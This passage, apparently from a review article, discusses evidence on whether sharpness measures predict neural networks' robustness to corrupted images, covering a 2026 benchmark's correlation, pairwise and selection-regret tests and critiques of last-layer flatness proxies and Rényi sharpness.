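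The first part is the ordinary generalization gap, and the second is the accuracy lost to corruption. The next table gives Ψ between sharpness (SAM step) and each part.

| Network | Training − clean | Clean − corrupted | Training − corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| ResNetV2-32 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| NiN | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

For ResNetV2-32, sharpness seems to predict the gap on corrupted images only because it predicts the gap on clean ones. It has almost no relation to the accuracy lost through corruption. The opposite is true for NiN.

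The near-zero value for ResNetV2-32 also comes from two opposite correlations that cancel. When only the learning rate varied, the correlation between sharpness and the accuracy lost through corruption was −0.52, so flatter networks lost more. When only weight decay varied, the correlation was 0.33, so flatter networks lost less. The learning rate thus changes the apparent effect of flatness here too, as Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected for CLIP.

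### Comparing pairs of settings

An average can hide cases in which a measure fails badly, so the second test uses individual pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as learning rate. It compares repeated runs of one setting with repeated runs of the other. The sign error is the weighted share of these comparisons that the measure ranks in the wrong order, with ties counting as half. A perfect measure scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5.

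The weights reduce the influence of differences that could be due to chance. For two runs whose gaps differ by Δ on n test images, the weight is

max(0, (1 − 2e^(−nΔ²/2))² − 0.5)

With 10,000 images, a difference of one percentage point gets no weight, two points get 0.03 and three points get 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5.

For NiN on corrupted images, many measures did no better than guessing when the learning rate varied, and some did worse. More measures, including several sharpness measures, were reliable when weight decay varied. A measure that does well on average could therefore still be a poor guide for tuning the learning rate.

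### Choosing one network

The third test uses each measure to pick one network from a set that shares an architecture and sweep. Regret is the chosen network's gap minus the smallest gap in the set, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. If the gaps range from 15 to 40 points and the chosen network has a gap of 20, its regret is (20 − 15)/(40 − 15) = 0.2.

In the main version, Nakai and colleagues kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, about three quarters of the total. They did not fix this threshold in advance, so they also report results without it. The table gives the mean regret over both kinds of noisy images.

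| Selected by | Training loss at most 0.01 | All networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness times distance moved | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Input gradient | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Sharpness (SAM step) | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 0.170 | 0.217 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| Calibration error | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |

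Two of the three best measures in the main version are sharpness measures, but their lead over clean validation accuracy is uncertain. The 95% intervals overlap, at 0.084 to 0.188 for the best sharpness measure and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy. They also assume that the 26 sets of networks are independent, although each network appears in one set for corrupted images and another for perturbed ones. On corrupted images alone, the best sharpness measure and validation accuracy almost tied, at 0.160 and 0.170.

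Many sharpness measures did much worse. Regret across the family ranged from 0.132 to 0.659 and averaged 0.291. For ResNetV2-32, the family average was 0.338, little better than the 0.364 from choosing at random. Advice to use a flatness measure is therefore poor unless it specifies which one.

Sharpness may be more useful for selecting networks when the corruption is severe. At the mildest of five levels, selecting by the SAM-step measure gave a regret of 0.138, compared with 0.129 for validation accuracy. At the most severe level, the SAM-step measure gave 0.103 and validation accuracy 0.365. This is consistent with clean accuracy becoming less informative as the shift grows. However, these results come from only five sets of networks at the mildest level and four at the most severe.

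Nakai and colleagues also chose the measure by its results on one kind of noisy image and then used it on the other. Choosing it on corrupted images and using it on perturbed ones gave a regret of 0.196, compared with 0.159 for choosing it on clean images. In the other direction, the regrets were 0.274 and 0.207. Both datasets contained Gaussian noise in this test, so choosing the measure on a closely related shift did not lead to a better choice than using clean images.

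### A small gap is not high accuracy

All three tests rate networks with a small gap as better, but Nakai and colleagues warn that such a network need not be the most accurate one on shifted images. Suppose one network scores 100% on training images and 80% on noisy images, and another scores 85% and 70%. The benchmark rates the second network higher because its gap is 15 points rather than 20, although it is 10 points less accurate on the noisy images.

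In the extreme case, a network that has learned nothing is right about 10% of the time on both the training and the noisy images, so its gap is zero and it counts as the best possible choice. This may explain some of the differences between the two columns of the regret table. Without the filter on training loss, selecting by validation accuracy looks much worse, perhaps because it avoids poor networks with small gaps.

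The filter mostly prevents this problem in the main version of the selection test. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.01 therefore allows at most 1.4% errors, so every remaining network has a training accuracy of at least 98.6%, which rules out the 85% network in the example. When two remaining networks are compared, the one with the smaller gap can be at most 1.4 points less accurate on noisy images.

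Thus only the filtered results are reasonable evidence about accuracy on noisy images, and the correlations were computed without the filter. Using the accuracy lost through corruption instead doesn't solve the problem, since a network with low clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose.

### How far the results extend

The benchmark covers only corrupted images, a narrow kind of shift. In Yoo and Yoon's earlier experiments, flatness tracked accuracy much better on corrupted images than on PACS or OfficeHome. Nakai and colleagues do not claim that their rankings hold for natural changes of domain, larger datasets, transformers or modern training methods.

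The benchmark's lack of large pretrained models may matter most. Its small networks were trained only on CIFAR-10, so high learning rates could not erode pretrained features as they may in CLIP. This could explain why the correlations with sharpness usually had the expected sign. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2023 study also included ResNets trained only on CIFAR-10. Without logit normalization, which the 2026 benchmark does not use either, the flatter of these ResNets tended to have higher error on corrupted images.

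### Measures based on the last layer

Some newer measures are meant to fix flaws in the definition of flatness. One of them, relative flatness, multiplies the curvature by the size of the weights so that rescaling has no effect. In practice, researchers often replace it with a simpler upper bound for the classifier layer:

B = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

Here W has one row of weights per class, h is the list of features given to the classifier, and p is the list of class probabilities.

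Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that two networks with identical predictions can have very different values of B. Adding the same numbers to every row of W shifts all the outputs equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With one feature and two classes, the weights (1, −1) and (11, 9) give the same probabilities, but ‖W‖² is 2 for the first pair and 202 for the second, which makes B 101 times as large. Subtracting the average row from W before computing B removes the ambiguity.

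The ambiguity was small in ordinary training. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, B started 10% to 12% above its corrected value and moved towards it as weight decay shrank the weights. But B doubles on average when the same classifier is written in another standard way, with one class's weights set to zero.

The ambiguity matters more when training uses B as a penalty or reward. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks that made identical predictions but whose values of B differed by a factor of 100. After one training step with B in the objective, the predictions differed in every pair. When the corrected measure replaced B, they stayed practically identical. The results of an experiment that manipulates B to test whether flatness causes generalization may therefore partly reflect which of several equivalent sets of weights a network happens to have.

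Opazo also found an error in a published guarantee that uses B to limit how much a small change to the input can raise the loss. The guarantee relies on the slope being zero for every example at a minimum of the average loss, but nonzero slopes of different examples can cancel. Suppose three identical inputs have the labels 1, 1 and 0. The best possible network gives label 1 a probability of two thirds, and the slope for each example is still not zero. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on an example with label 1 by 0.0023, over 210 times the guaranteed limit.

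The same objection applies to any attempt to infer robustness to changed images from curvature alone. Opazo's correction adds the slope back into the bound. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and modular arithmetic, and none tested accuracy under a distribution shift.

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derived an exact formula for the Hessian trace of a final convolutional layer. For one image, the trace is

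‖φ̄‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ̄ is the average patch of the layer's input. The sum equals the factor 1 − ‖p‖² in B. With two classes, it is 0.18 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.02 for 0.99 and 0.01, so a more confident network looks flatter even if it classifies every image the same way. They combine the trace with relative flatness and report a strong correlation with the generalization gap on standard image benchmarks, which is evidence about in-distribution data only.

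### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how unevenly curvature is spread over directions instead of how large it is. They divide each eigenvalue λᵢ of a layer's Hessian by the trace, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities. Rényi sharpness is then the negative of their Rényi entropy:

−[1/(1 − α)] · log Σ (λᵢ / tr H)^α

The parameter α controls how much the largest eigenvalues count. With α = 2, a layer with curvatures of 100 and 1 has a Rényi sharpness of −0.02, and one with curvatures of 60 and 60 has −0.69. The second layer is flatter by this measure, although its trace is larger.

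Rescaling a layer multiplies all its curvatures by the same factor, and dividing by the trace cancels that factor. This solves the rescaling problem for whole layers but also discards the overall size of the curvature. Curvatures of 600 and 600 have the same Rényi sharpness as 60 and 60, even though the same small change to the weights raises the loss ten times as much in the first case.

The paper reports strong correlations between the measure and generalization, and training against a variant of the measure did better than ordinary SAM. Its two theorems assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so they give no guarantee under a shift. But the argument behind them, much like Yoo and Yoon's, treats new data as slightly altered training data and translates the alteration into a change in the weights, so it would face the same difficulty with a change as large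 as the one from photographs to sketches.
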